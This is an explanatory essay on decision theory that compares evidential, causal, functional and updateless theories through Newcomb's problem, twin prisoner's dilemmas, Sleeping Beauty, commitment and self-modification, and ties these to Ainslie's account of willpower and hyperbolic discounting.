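# Correlated choices across time, commitment and self-modification in decision theory

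## Decision theories and choices made over time

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that has beliefs and preferences and picks among options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The usual approach gives each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how much the agent wants it, and each possible state of the world a probability, which is a number for how strongly the agent believes in it. The agent then picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. The main rival theories all accept this approach but disagree about which probabilities to use in the average.

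There are two standard answers. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the news is that one has chosen them. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. The paper *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which argues against both, gives a formula for each. Write a for an act, s for a state of the world, and u(a, s) for the utility of doing a when the state is s. Then:

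EDT: EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

CDT: EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(a)) · u(a, s)

The only difference is the "do". P(s | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of s given that the agent does a, so it reflects everything that tends to go along with a, whether or not a causes it. The do-operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. To work out P(s | do(a)), one sets the act to a, cuts every arrow that leads into the act, and updates only what lies downstream of it. For example, a storm is more probable conditional on a low barometer reading, but pushing the needle down with a finger, which is the kind of intervention "do" represents, does not make a storm more likely.

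In most everyday decisions the two formulas give the same answer, because the things correlated with an act are the things it causes. They give different answers when the agent's choice and something else in the world depend on the same facts about the agent.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of this sort comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. In the version given by Yudkowsky and Soares in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a clear box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. She has since left, and nothing the agent does now will change what is in the box.

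For an evidential decision theorist, one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, and two-boxing is strong evidence that it isn't:

One-box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

A causal decision theorist has no use for the 99%. Let p be the probability, whatever it is, that the box is full. The act has no influence on p, so p is the same on both lines:

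One-box: p × $1,000,000

Two-box: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is.

The theories disagree even when the predictor is much less accurate than this. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility as soon as her accuracy passes 50.05%. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, point out that employers guess their staff's honesty, and parents their children's intentions, much better than chance. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, also holds that Newcomb scenarios with moderately good predictors are feasible, and argues that one should take both boxes in those scenarios. He remarks that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus.

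The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an argument for two-boxing in which the agent has a friend who can see into the opaque box and will signal which choice pays more. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent knows this in advance, so there is no reason to wait for the signal before taking both. One-boxers answer that people who took one box nearly always left with a million. Two-boxers reply that people who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but nobody gets rich by buying the more expensive ticket. On this view, the one-boxers had better options and chose the slightly worse one. The two sides disagree about whether a correlation that an act does not cause should count in the act's favour, and the same issue arises when the correlated event is another choice by the same agent.

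### Two newer theories

Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, ranks acts by what would follow if one's decision procedure had that output wherever it is run. FDT and its relatives are also called logical decision theory (LDT). FDT's formula is like CDT's, but it intervenes on the output of the function the agent is computing instead of on the agent's physical act. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other to. Their results are linked by a logical dependence, which holds because both are outputs of the same computation. Yudkowsky and Soares use the wider term "subjunctive dependence", which also covers causal dependence. A good predictor has an accurate model of the agent's procedure, so an FDT agent supposes that the prediction varies with the procedure's output, calculates the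 same expected values as the evidential theorist ($990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing), and one-boxes. FDT differs from EDT when a correlation does not come from a shared computation. If a lesion caused both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself were harmless, an EDT agent (on the usual reading) would abstain because smoking would be bad news, while FDT and CDT agents would smoke. The theory is unfinished because applying it requires saying what would be true if a function had an output that it does not in fact have, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of this. It is also contested, and the critical essay *On Functional Decision Theory* treats one-boxing as irrational even in a case where almost everyone who does it ends up with the million.

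Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In its developed form it ranks policies instead of single acts. A policy is a function from possible observations to acts, such as "take an umbrella if the sky is grey, and leave it at home otherwise". A UDT agent picks the policy that is best from the standpoint of its prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with before it has observed anything, and then follows that policy whatever it observes. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a policy f as

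EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

where E ranges over the ways the world might run, U(E) is the utility of each, and M(f, E) is the probability of E on the supposition that the agent implements f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest score, and when it observes X it does f*(X), with no further calculation. CDT and EDT agents, by contrast, first update on what they have seen and then look for the best act, so that possibilities their evidence has ruled out drop from the sum. For a UDT agent those possibilities keep their weight. The encyclopedia entry LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* puts the idea more simply: the agent behaves as though it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make. The border with FDT is not sharp, since Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that their own preferred version of FDT ranks policies too.

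### The prisoner's dilemma against a twin

Newcomb's problem has a predictor in it, which makes it feel like a trick. The same structure turns up with two ordinary choosers. In a prisoner's dilemma two agents each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Let the payoffs to the first agent be these (the second agent's are the mirror image):

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
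|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the other player is a psychological twin, who has the same information and reasons in the same way. A CDT agent defects because defecting yields more whatever the twin does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). The twin defects for the same reason, and each gets 1. An EDT agent treats its own cooperation as strong evidence that the twin will cooperate. If the two are exactly alike, it compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. An FDT agent also cooperates, because the same procedure determines both choices.

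Whether a link between two choices should change what an evidential agent does depends on the stakes as well as on the strength of the link. Suppose an EDT agent with an imperfect twin is 80% confident that the twin will choose as it does, the figure that *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses for a like-minded partner. Cooperating then has an evidential expected utility of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and defecting has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, so the agent still cooperates. If its confidence is below five-sevenths, or about 71%, it defects. The threshold for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is much lower, at 50.05%, because the prize is so much larger than the thousand dollars.

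### Adding time

In all of these cases the agent chooses once, but real agents choose repeatedly. A time-slice is the agent as it is at one moment, with the evidence it has then. For example, a student on Sunday night, before seeing the exam, and the same student on Monday afternoon, after seeing it, are two time-slices of one agent. The philosopher Edward McClennen wrote of a "political economy of past and future selves", in which the earlier self chooses first and the later self, which may have aims of its own, has to deal with the result.

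Everitt and colleagues found that EDT can be extended from one choice to a sequence of choices in two ways. They define a policy as a function that takes everything the agent has done and observed so far and returns its next act. An evidential agent can treat only its next act as evidence, or it can treat its whole future policy as evidence. In one of their examples, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. The agent that conditions on its whole policy reflects that it would not pet the kitten, takes this as a sign that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. The agent that conditions only on its next act makes no such inference and goes to the doctor. For CDT, the two approaches are equivalent. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same probabilities for the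 next observation as intervening on the next act, because a causal agent never treats its own acts as evidence.

An agent that foresees its later choices may want to influence them by making a commitment, a present step that makes a later act certain or much more likely. Ulysses makes one when he has his crew tie him to the mast before the ship reaches the Sirens. Everitt and colleagues add a commitment to Newcomb's problem by letting the agent pay $300,000 to sign a contract that obliges it to pay $2,000 if it two-boxes. The contract makes two-boxing $1,000 worse than one-boxing instead of $1,000 better. A CDT agent signs if the offer comes before the prediction, because signing can then cause the predictor to fill the box, but refuses if the offer comes after. By signing early, it ends up with about $700,000 instead of $1,000 when the predictor is near-perfect. An EDT agent would one-box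 anyway, so it declines the contract and keeps its $300,000.

Self-modification, a more drastic step than commitment, means replacing one's own decision procedure with another. For example, a program that expects to meet predictors next week might rewrite its code tonight so that it will one-box. The agent that acts after the change is called the successor. A CDT agent has reason to modify itself in this way, and the procedure it would choose for its successor is called son-of-CDT.

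An agent would have less need for commitment devices or self-modification if it could count on itself to follow through. Such an agent is dynamically consistent, meaning that it later does what it earlier judged best to do at that point. A person who sets an alarm for six, fully intending to get up, and then goes back to sleep is not dynamically consistent. A test described on LessWrong gives the agent the chance to fix its decision early. The agent fails if there are cases where it strictly prefers a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. CDT agents fail in Newcomb's problem, and both CDT and EDT agents fail in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks for money after a coin toss that could have come out in the agent's favor.

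*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) sets out a causal theorist's possible reply to the charge that the CDT agent is inconsistent. Unlike the sleeper, who wants one thing at night and another in the morning, the CDT agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 throughout. Only the decision's influence changes, because an early decision can affect the predictor and a late one can't. Yudkowsky answers that someone who one-boxes because of an old resolution receives the same money as someone who one-boxes on the spot, and that if outcomes are the point of deciding, the date of the decision should not matter. The causal theorist seems right that no preference has reversed, but the CDT agent still pays $300,000 for the contract to get a disposition that other agents have for free.

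If an agent's later self will run the same reasoning as its present self, it can also be seen as a kind of twin that chooses at a different time. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this idea when they explain that an FDT agent does not imagine its decision function returning different outputs today and tomorrow for the same input, any more than it imagines the sum 6288 + 1048 changing from one week to the next. Unlike an ordinary twin, though, tomorrow's self remembers today, so its input is different, and today's self can causally influence it, for example with a contract or physical restraint. This leaves open whether an agent whose choices at different times come from the same reasoning can ever act independently of its earlier or later self.

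## Ways an agent's choices at different times can be linked

Whether an agent can act independently of its earlier or later self depends partly on what links the two. Suppose Anna decides on Monday whether to save £50 or spend it, and faces the same choice on Tuesday. Causation, a common disposition, a shared computation, or a predictor could link her two choices. Decision theories disagree about which of these links should affect what she does.

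### Four kinds of link

A link is causal if the first act changes the probability of the second. For example, Anna's choices on Monday and Tuesday are causally linked if P(she saves on Tuesday | do(she saves on Monday)) differs from P(she saves on Tuesday | do(she spends on Monday)). The link can come from memory, if she recalls on Tuesday that she saved and doesn't want to break her streak. It can also come from habit, or from a contract she signs on Monday that includes a fine for spending. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, lists other ways to bind a later self, such as putting money in escrow, promising in public or, for an agent with access to its own decision algorithm, rewriting it.

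Causal links run only from earlier to later, and they last only as long as whatever carries them. A standard puzzle about a woman called Sleeping Beauty shows how one can fail. She goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday without knowing what day it is. If a fair coin landed heads, she never wakes again. If it landed tails, a drug erases her memory of Monday and she wakes once more on Tuesday, again not knowing the day. Armstrong allows that Beauty can commit her later selves on Sunday, but on Monday she can't commit her Tuesday self, who won't remember the commitment. (A locked door would still hold someone who had forgotten locking it, so amnesia defeats only the commitments that work through memory.)

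In an evidential link, the first choice is a sign of the second but doesn't influence it. Any link makes one choice evidence about the other, so the label is most useful when a common cause, such as a thrifty disposition, is the only connection between the choices. P(Anna saves on Tuesday | she saves on Monday) is then higher than P(Anna saves on Tuesday | she spends on Monday). The difference disappears if Monday's act is set by an intervention, written do(she saves on Monday) or do(she spends on Monday), because an act she was forced into would be no evidence about her thrift.

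Two choices have a logical link if they are outputs of the same function for the same input. *Operationalizing FDT* (Hebbar 2026) describes a case in which someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each time the agent can press a green button or do nothing. The agent gets $1,000 if it presses in at least two of the runs, and loses $1 for every press. If it presses, all three runs press and it comes out $997 ahead. A CDT agent that knows the other two runs will match each other doesn't press. Either both of them press or neither does, so its own press can't affect whether it wins the prize, and it concludes that pressing would only lose $1. It would press if it saw more than a one in a thousand chance that the other two would differ, because its press would decide the outcome if they did. The reasoning is the same whether the runs happen side by side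 or on successive days with no memory in between.

Beauty's two wakings are a case of that second sort. Armstrong supposes that at each waking she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails, and that she cares only about the total she raises for some cause. Whatever she decides on Monday she will also decide on Tuesday, since nothing she can observe differs. At a price of £x, then, a policy of buying loses x once if the coin landed heads and gains 1 − x twice if it landed tails:

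½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

This is positive for any price below two-thirds of a pound. If she considered one purchase by itself, with even odds on the coin, she would pay at most 50p.

The remaining kind of link goes through a predictor, who uses a model of the agent to predict a choice and then acts on that prediction. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once he is there. His later choice is linked to the rescue, although it doesn't cause it. The predictor can also be the agent's own earlier self. Suppose Anna can save £50 on Monday and £50 on Tuesday towards a £100 deposit, and £50 alone is no use to her. She saves on Monday only if she predicts that she will also save on Tuesday. If she predicts well, her choice on Monday depends on what sort of choice she will make on Tuesday.

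Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only the causal links between an agent's choices. Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts every link that leaves the choices correlated given what the agent already knows. Functional decision theory (FDT) ignores correlation due to a common disposition, as it does in the smoking lesion problem. It counts a forecast to the extent that the forecaster has modelled the agent's decision procedure.

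### Measuring a link

Let A and B be two choosers, who may be two time-slices of one person. A can do x or y, and x' is the option of B's that corresponds to x. The strength of the link from A's choice to B's is

d(B|A) = P(B does x' | A does x) − P(B does x' | A does y)

Finnveden uses the letter d in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* The value of d is 1 for an exact twin, 0 for an unconnected stranger, and negative if B tends to do the opposite of A.

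Suppose Anna thinks it equally likely that she is thrifty, in which case she saves on any given day with probability 0.9, and that she is a spender, in which case she saves with probability 0.1. Suppose also that her type is the only thing connecting the two days. She saves on Monday with probability 0.5, and on both days with probability 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41. This gives:

P(saves Tuesday | saves Monday) = 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82

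P(saves Tuesday | spends Monday) = 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18

d = 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64

On an evidential view, saving on Monday is therefore quite good news about Tuesday. But d uses the probabilities A holds while deciding, which depend on what A knows. If old bank statements had already convinced Anna that she is thrifty, she would put the chance of saving on Tuesday at 0.9 whatever she did on Monday, and d would be 0. Knowing her type would screen off one choice from the other, and remembering many past choices could have much the same effect. So d can change from one decision to the next, even for the same two people, and it need not be equal in both directions.

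The value of d also doesn't indicate its source. If a contract signed on Monday raised the chance of saving on Tuesday from 0.18 to 0.82, d would again be 0.64. A CDT agent would count all of that difference, but none of the 0.64 that comes from Anna's type.

Calculating d requires deciding which of B's options corresponds to x. This is easy for Anna because she faces the same choice twice. It would be harder if Tuesday's decision were whether to go for a run. Saving might correspond to running, since both take self-control, or to staying in, since both are cautious. Finnveden discusses this problem in *Asymmetric ECL* for agents who cooperate because their choices are correlated, and notes that it is sometimes unclear what counts as an "analogous action".

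### Correlation with a choice and correlation with a belief

An agent's choice may be correlated with another agent's choice, or with the other agent's belief about what the first will choose. These two kinds of correlation work differently, though people often treat them as the same.

Suppose two civilizations see each other once through a wormhole, and each sends one person to play a game. A player who cooperates runs a 1% risk of death, and a player who defects imposes a 2% risk on the other. Each player is safer defecting, whatever the other does. But for a self-interested player who follows evidential decision theory (EDT), cooperating is evidence that the other player will cooperate too. If it raises the probability of that by d, cooperating adds one percentage point of risk and removes 2 × d points, so the player should cooperate if d is above 0.5.

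Part of d may come from correlation in the narrow sense, meaning similarity between the players. Both are people taken out of ordinary life and asked how kind to be to an alien, and they may think about it in similar ways. Let C be this part of d. C could be very small, since a player who has watched others play such games has already learned much of what its own choice would have revealed.

The other part of d, which we can call R, comes from reciprocity. Suppose the alien's policy is to cooperate only with those it predicts will cooperate. The two players need not think alike for this to matter, but the alien must predict the human well and act on its prediction. This resembles a trade in which each side hands something over on condition that the other does, but with predictions in place of communication. If C is 0.2 and R is 0.35, the total of 0.55 is enough for cooperation, although neither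 part would be enough alone. R is hard to make large because the alien's belief about the human also depends on many things besides the human's current choice, such as how similar people behaved before. A CDT player would count R only if the alien predicted by running a simulation so faithful that the player might be inside it.

Similarity and reciprocity can be hard to tell apart. Someone may be kind because their ancestors kept meeting kind people, and that inherited kindness could be a similarity or a sort of stored prediction, depending on why the trait spread. If kindness benefited their ancestors only when shown to those who would return it, evolution was selecting for good predictions, and the link is reciprocity. If both parties inherited the same way of deciding, the link is similarity.

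Similarity and reciprocity can both link one agent's choices at different times. Anna's thrift links her two choices through similarity, and her forecast about the deposit links them through reciprocity, with her Monday self in the alien's role. Unlike in the wormhole case, by Tuesday she can usually remember what she predicted and did on Monday.

### Links that hold because the agents believe in them

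Agents can discover a link between their decisions, but their beliefs can also help create one. Armstrong defines a *linking* between two agents' decisions as a restriction on the joint decisions they could reach, such as "we will both do the same thing" or "we will do opposite things". A *self-confirming linking* is one that is true if both agents believe it.

The prisoner's dilemma from earlier, with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, shows the difference. If both players believe they will do the same thing, each compares 3 with 1 and cooperates, so their belief is true. If both believe they will do opposite things, each compares 0 for cooperating against a defector with 5 for defecting against a cooperator, so both defect and their belief is false.

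Armstrong says CDT can itself be seen as accepting a linking, roughly "the other agent will maximise its utility as if we decided independently". Two players who believe this both defect, as independent deciders would, so their belief confirms itself. The same two agents can therefore have more than one self-confirming linking available. In this game, one gives each player 3 and the other gives each player 1, so a belief that would prove true if both players held it may not be one they should hold.

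Some linkings fail in a less obvious way. Armstrong returns to the coupon and gives each waking an independent 50% chance of finding it attractive enough to be worth an extra 5p. At prices below two-thirds of a pound, or more than 5p above that, acting on the assumption "we will decide alike" still makes it true. Between those prices, the assumption can be false. At 68p, a Beauty who assumes that both wakings decide alike expects to lose 2p by buying if she doesn't find the coupon attractive, and to gain 3p if she does. If only one waking finds it attractive, that one buys and the other refuses, so they don't decide alike. If neither makes the assumption, both refuse, and they do decide alike.

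Armstrong proposes anthropic decision theory, in which agents look for self-confirming linkings and adopt them with any agent that would do the same. He motivates it with an imaginary brand that compels anyone who bears it to cooperate with every other bearer. A CDT agent already in a dilemma has no reason to take the brand, but a common ancestor of both players would want them both to have it. An agent's time-slices always have such an ancestor. On Sunday, for example, Beauty would want both of her later selves to reason as if their decisions were linked, and she can arrange it.

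### The person and the decision algorithm

Anna on Tuesday has a day's more memories than Anna on Monday, and may feel different. If only exact copies could make logically linked choices, a real person's choices at different times would almost never be linked. Some defenders of logical decision theory reply that the copy need not be exact. They distinguish the whole person, including memories and moods, from the decision algorithm, the much smaller part that settles simple, abstract choices.

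They illustrate this with a predictor called Omicron, who can't predict what a given person would draw but can easily work out whether that person would take one box or two. A drawing depends on the whole person, whereas the choice of boxes may depend only on a short calculation that Omicron can also do. On this account, it is a little misleading to say that the person controls what Omicron put in the box, because the algorithm controls it and the person also follows that algorithm. Similarly, someone might place a bet after checking on a calculator whether 7 divides 1331. If somebody else later tests whether 1331 is prime, the test includes that same check, but the longer calculation didn't cause the bet.

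If this is right, the logical link between a person's choices at two times would be strong for a simple problem that the person solves by a settled rule, and weak for anything that depends on their mood that day. A choice also can't influence anything that happened before the algorithm that produces it first ran, whether in the person or in a predictor.

The picture fits people who have settled on a decision theory better than people who haven't. Someone torn between CDT and LDT will decide partly by temperament and by whichever argument they heard last, so the choice depends on nearly everything about them. Critics have based an objection on this. Suppose Omicron can work out what CDT and LDT each recommend, but can neither predict nor observe which one the waverer will adopt. The contents of the box then don't vary with the waverer's decision, so d is 0. Becoming a one-boxer would gain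 the waverer nothing and would cost them the extra $1,000. The waverer therefore has reason to become a successor that one-boxes against predictors who can foresee the change and two-boxes against Omicron. Unlike a pure LDT agent, this successor takes its own history into account. The objection seems sound. It doesn't undermine the distinction between person and algorithm, but it shows that a predictor who understands an algorithm gives nobody a reason to adopt it unless the predictor can also tell who has adopted it.

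### When two computations count as the same

Two choices are logically linked only if they come from the same function, and there is no agreed test for whether they do. Two people may form the same beliefs, one from a newspaper and the other from the radio, and then reason identically. Their whole histories are different computations, but they share the last step, which seems to be what matters for whether they should cooperate. Where the last step begins depends on what one counts as part of the algorithm and what one counts as input. If Anna's knowledge is part of her algorithm, she runs a new algorithm every day. If it is an input, she runs the same algorithm for years but on different inputs, and the definition covers only outputs for the same input.

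Physical descriptions don't help much in identifying which algorithm an agent runs. Even in a world that consisted only of a grid of cells switching on and off by fixed rules, some patterns would amount to computers running programs, and one would still need a rule for identifying those programs. Defenders of FDT concede that this problem is deep and unsolved but deny that their theory created it. One suggestion is that the parties build a shared algorithm from their common knowledge about each other and let it guide their choices to an agreed extent. This would replace the search for the algorithm that each party happens to run. Different groups would then share different algorithms, and a person might share more with next week's self than with next year's.

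A second difficulty, which Yudkowsky and Soares concede, is supposing that a function has an output it doesn't have. The output is logically necessary, so the supposition describes an impossible world. The blogger jackmastermind, in *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, calls the need to model such worlds a big challenge for FDT.

Hebbar tries to address it with a logical causal graph, in which the variables are logical facts and an arrow runs from one fact to another if the first determines the second. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from "my algorithm one-boxes" to "the million is in the box", and none runs back. The agent decides by setting the value of the fact about its own algorithm and following the arrows. In Parfit's hitchhiker, Hebbar puts the value of rescue at 1,000 and the cost of paying at 1. The traveller ends up with 999 if his algorithm pays, because the driver rescues him, and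 with 0 if it doesn't.

By the time he has to pay, though, the traveller can see that he is already in town. In an ordinary causal graph everything downstream of an act lies in the future, so the agent can't have observed it. In a logical graph the agent may have. Hebbar therefore has to decide whether the agent should forget such observations before it supposes that its algorithm does one thing or another, and also whether to cut the arrows that lead into the choice, as Pearl's do-operator does:

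| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the arrows into the choice | Doesn't pay the driver | Pays |
| Leave the arrows in place | Doesn't pay (this is EDT) | Pays |

Only an agent that forgets will pay the driver without having committed itself beforehand. Hebbar is unsure whether such an agent should also cut the arrows. The two forgetful versions act differently if an agent has somehow proved that it will either die early or burn $10, but not both, even though burning money has no influence on its death. The version that leaves the arrows in place burns the money, and the other doesn't.

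That leaves the question of where the arrows come from. In ordinary statistics a causal graph implies that certain variables become independent once the values of others are known, and one can check a proposed graph against data. Hebbar wants to check logical graphs in the same way, using the probabilities that an agent gives to logical facts it hasn't yet worked out. Different graphs can imply the same pattern of independence, but he expects this to matter little in practice because real graphs contain so many variables. The greater trouble is that an agent who already knows the facts gives them probabilities near 0 or 1, and the pattern vanishes. He has three proposals:

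- The agent could use its own model of the world and rewind it to a state in which it didn't yet know the answers. Hebbar has no specific method for the rewinding.
- The model could be a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them step by step. Going back to an earlier step would then serve as the rewinding.
- One could call two facts dependent if their shortest proofs share structure, so that having a proof of one helps in writing a proof of the other. Since full proofs are rarely necessary for confidence, Hebbar would extend this to looser, heuristic arguments. It needs no rewinding, but he hasn't checked that it yields the graphs one would expect.

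A commenter asked how the proof-based measure could register negative dependence, where one fact makes another less likely. The reply was that it can't, because having a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove. For example, if Anna's rule were to do on Tuesday the opposite of what she did on Monday, her choices would be firmly linked, with a d of −1. Shared structure in the proofs might show that the choices are linked, but not in which direction.

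Hebbar's procedure currently starts with an intuitive guess at the graph, which the agent revises until the pattern of independence fits. He acknowledges that a proper formalization would not need the guess. For an agent that chooses on two days, the guess includes whether both choices depend on a single node, so that setting one sets the other, or on two nodes that the agent could set separately.

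## Present choices as evidence about one's later choices

If two of a person's choices come from the same temperament or the same reasoning, making the first tells her something about the second. The psychiatrist George Ainslie bases a theory of willpower on this. Someone trying to give up smoking may know that one cigarette would do her almost no harm, and refuse it anyway because smoking tonight would be a sign that she will smoke tomorrow and next week. In Ainslie's account, she treats tonight's choice as a precedent, which puts a series of later choices at stake.

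### Why preferences change as a reward gets close

The theory starts from how people value delayed rewards. Economists have traditionally assumed exponential discounting, in which each day of delay takes the same proportion off a reward's value. Someone who discounts this way and prefers 100 on day 12 to 40 on day 10 will still prefer it when day 10 arrives. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, argues that people and animals follow a hyperbolic curve instead:

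value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

Here k measures impatience. The value drops steeply over short delays and then flattens out.

Suppose k is 1 per day, and a person can have 40 now or 100 in two days. The 100 is worth 100/3 = 33.3 to her now, so she takes the 40. Five days earlier she would have valued the 40 at 40/6 = 6.7 and the 100 at 100/8 = 12.5, so she would have preferred to wait. Her preference switches eight hours before the 40 becomes available, although she has learned nothing new.

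Experimenters have found such reversals in pigeons as well as people. Some reversals happen over years, which makes them hard to attribute to a surge of appetite. Ainslie describes findings in which people who preferred $50 after one year to $100 after three often lost that preference when both delays were three years longer. In another experiment, pigeons pecked a key whose only effect was to prevent them from later choosing a small immediate reward.

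### Adding up a series

Now suppose the choice between 40 at once and 100 two days later comes round every five days. The second pair of rewards arrives on days 5 and 7, and is worth 6.7 and 12.5 today. The third arrives on days 10 and 12, and is worth 3.6 and 7.7. If the person could settle several choices together, she would compare these totals:

| Number of choices | Always take the 40 | Always wait for the 100 |
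|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 45.8 |
| 3 | 50.3 | 53.5 |

With three choices in the bundle, she prefers to wait, because the later pairs are still far off and at that distance she values the larger reward more. The first choice and the way she discounts each reward are the same as before.

Exponential discounting can't produce this result. The values in each later pair would be those in the first pair multiplied by a common factor, so the option worth more in the first pair would also be worth more in total. Ainslie also compares the two kinds of curve on a series of rewards of 10, spaced 10 time units apart, with both curves set so that the first reward is worth 1 at the start. Ten such rewards are worth 1.11 in total under exponential discounting and 3.08 under hyperbolic discounting.

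Many economists prefer a compromise in which people discount exponentially but give extra weight to immediate rewards. Ainslie concedes that bundling can work in that model too, if the underlying discount rate is low. But he objects that the model then assumes the patience it should explain, since infants start out with steep discount rates.

### How strong the link has to be

Normally, though, a person can't settle all three choices today. In five days she will again face a choice between 40 and 33.3, and again want the 40. The later rewards count in favor of waiting today only if waiting today makes later waiting more likely, or is at least a sign of it.

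How strong a sign is enough follows from the figures above. Waiting today costs her 40 − 33.3 = 6.7. Waiting on the next two occasions, instead of taking the 40 each time, would gain her 5.8 and 4.1 at today's values, or 9.9 altogether. Let d, the strength of the link, be how much waiting today raises the probability that she waits on each later occasion. An evidential decision theory (EDT) agent with these values should wait if

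d × 9.9 > 6.7

which requires d to be above about 0.67. Anna, whose thrift gave her choices a d of 0.64, would just fail to wait if she had these preferences and three choices ahead of her. With four choices the threshold falls to about 0.52 and she would wait. With ten it is 0.29.

Old bank statements could bring Anna's d down to 0, but even a little doubt about her type would raise it again. Suppose an ex-smoker is 99% sure that she is reliable, meaning that she abstains on any given day with probability 0.999, and gives a 1% chance to being shaky, meaning that she abstains with probability 0.5. She learns almost nothing from another day without a cigarette, after which her chance of abstaining tomorrow is 99.6%. If she smokes, the probability that she is shaky rises to 83%, and her chance of abstaining tomorrow falls to 58%. Her d is therefore about 0.41, nearly all of it due to how much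 she would learn from a lapse. This fits Ainslie's remark that the most influential self-predictions, such as "I am not the kind of person who gets drunk", are also the ones that a single lapse harms most.

### Bargaining between successive selves

Ainslie describes a person's successive selves as engaged in "limited warfare". They share long-term aims such as staying sober, but each wants to make an exception for the drink in front of her. He compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which drinking counts as defecting. Two people can keep cooperating in such a game because they fear retaliation, but a later self has neither the desire nor the ability to punish an earlier one. She can, however, lose confidence in the selves who come after her. If Saturday's self drinks, Sunday's self has less reason to believe that later selves will stay sober. Her own effort then seems likely to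 be wasted, so she drinks as well.

The link between Saturday's choice and Sunday's is partly causal, because on Sunday she remembers Saturday's drink and the memory changes what she does. The rest of the link is only evidential, because the drink also reveals something about her temperament, and a causal decision theory (CDT) agent would ignore that part. Ainslie's account doesn't separate the two. The distinction matters little for explaining why people resist temptation, but it does matter for judging whether they have reason to.

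Ainslie's main argument that present choices matter as precedents is a thought experiment known as Monterosso's problem. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her that from tomorrow she will smoke a pack a day, whatever she does tonight, she has no reason to refuse the cigarette, because refusing would achieve nothing. If the angel instead tells her that after today she will never smoke again, whatever she does tonight, she also has no reason to refuse, because the cigarette would be harmless. Refusing seems worth the effort only while her future smoking is in doubt. He adds that tonight's cigarette has no physical consequences for her later choices, and concludes that it must matter as a test case.

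A causal decision theorist could use the same story to argue for smoking. The smoker will either relapse or not, and the angel has shown that she would want tonight's cigarette in both cases, so she may as well smoke it without consulting the angel. Two-boxers reason in the same way about the friend who can see into the opaque box. The argument holds only if tonight's choice has no influence on whether she relapses, and it would have some influence if remembering a lapse weakened her tomorrow. The story therefore shows that her reason to refuse depends on a link between tonight's choice and her later ones, but not whether that link has to be causal.

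### The bundling experiments

Experimenters have tested whether people become more patient when a single decision settles a whole series of choices, and whether they become more patient when they make the choices one at a time but regard the first as a sign of the rest.

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested both on undergraduates in 2001. As Ainslie describes the study, they first used an auction to find the smallest early sum of money that each student preferred to a larger, later one. One group then made five choices between such sums, several days apart. A second group made all five choices at the time of the first and received the rewards on the same schedule. A much larger proportion of the second group chose the later rewards. A third group chose separately, like the first, but was told that their present choice was "the best indication of how you will choose every time". This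 group chose the later rewards more often than the first group but less often than the second. Kirby and Guastello found the same pattern when they repeated the procedure with slices of pizza.

The students who made all five choices at once had nothing to predict, since one decision fixed everything. Their patience supports the arithmetic of bundling but doesn't bear on precedent, because a CDT agent with hyperbolic preferences would have behaved the same way. The third group's result does bear on self-prediction. The first group's choices were presumably linked too, so the instruction seems to have changed whether the students thought about the link. The result can't show whether students in the third group took their first choice to be a cause of the later ones or only a sign of them. They may also have taken the instruction as a hint that the experimenters wanted them to be patient.

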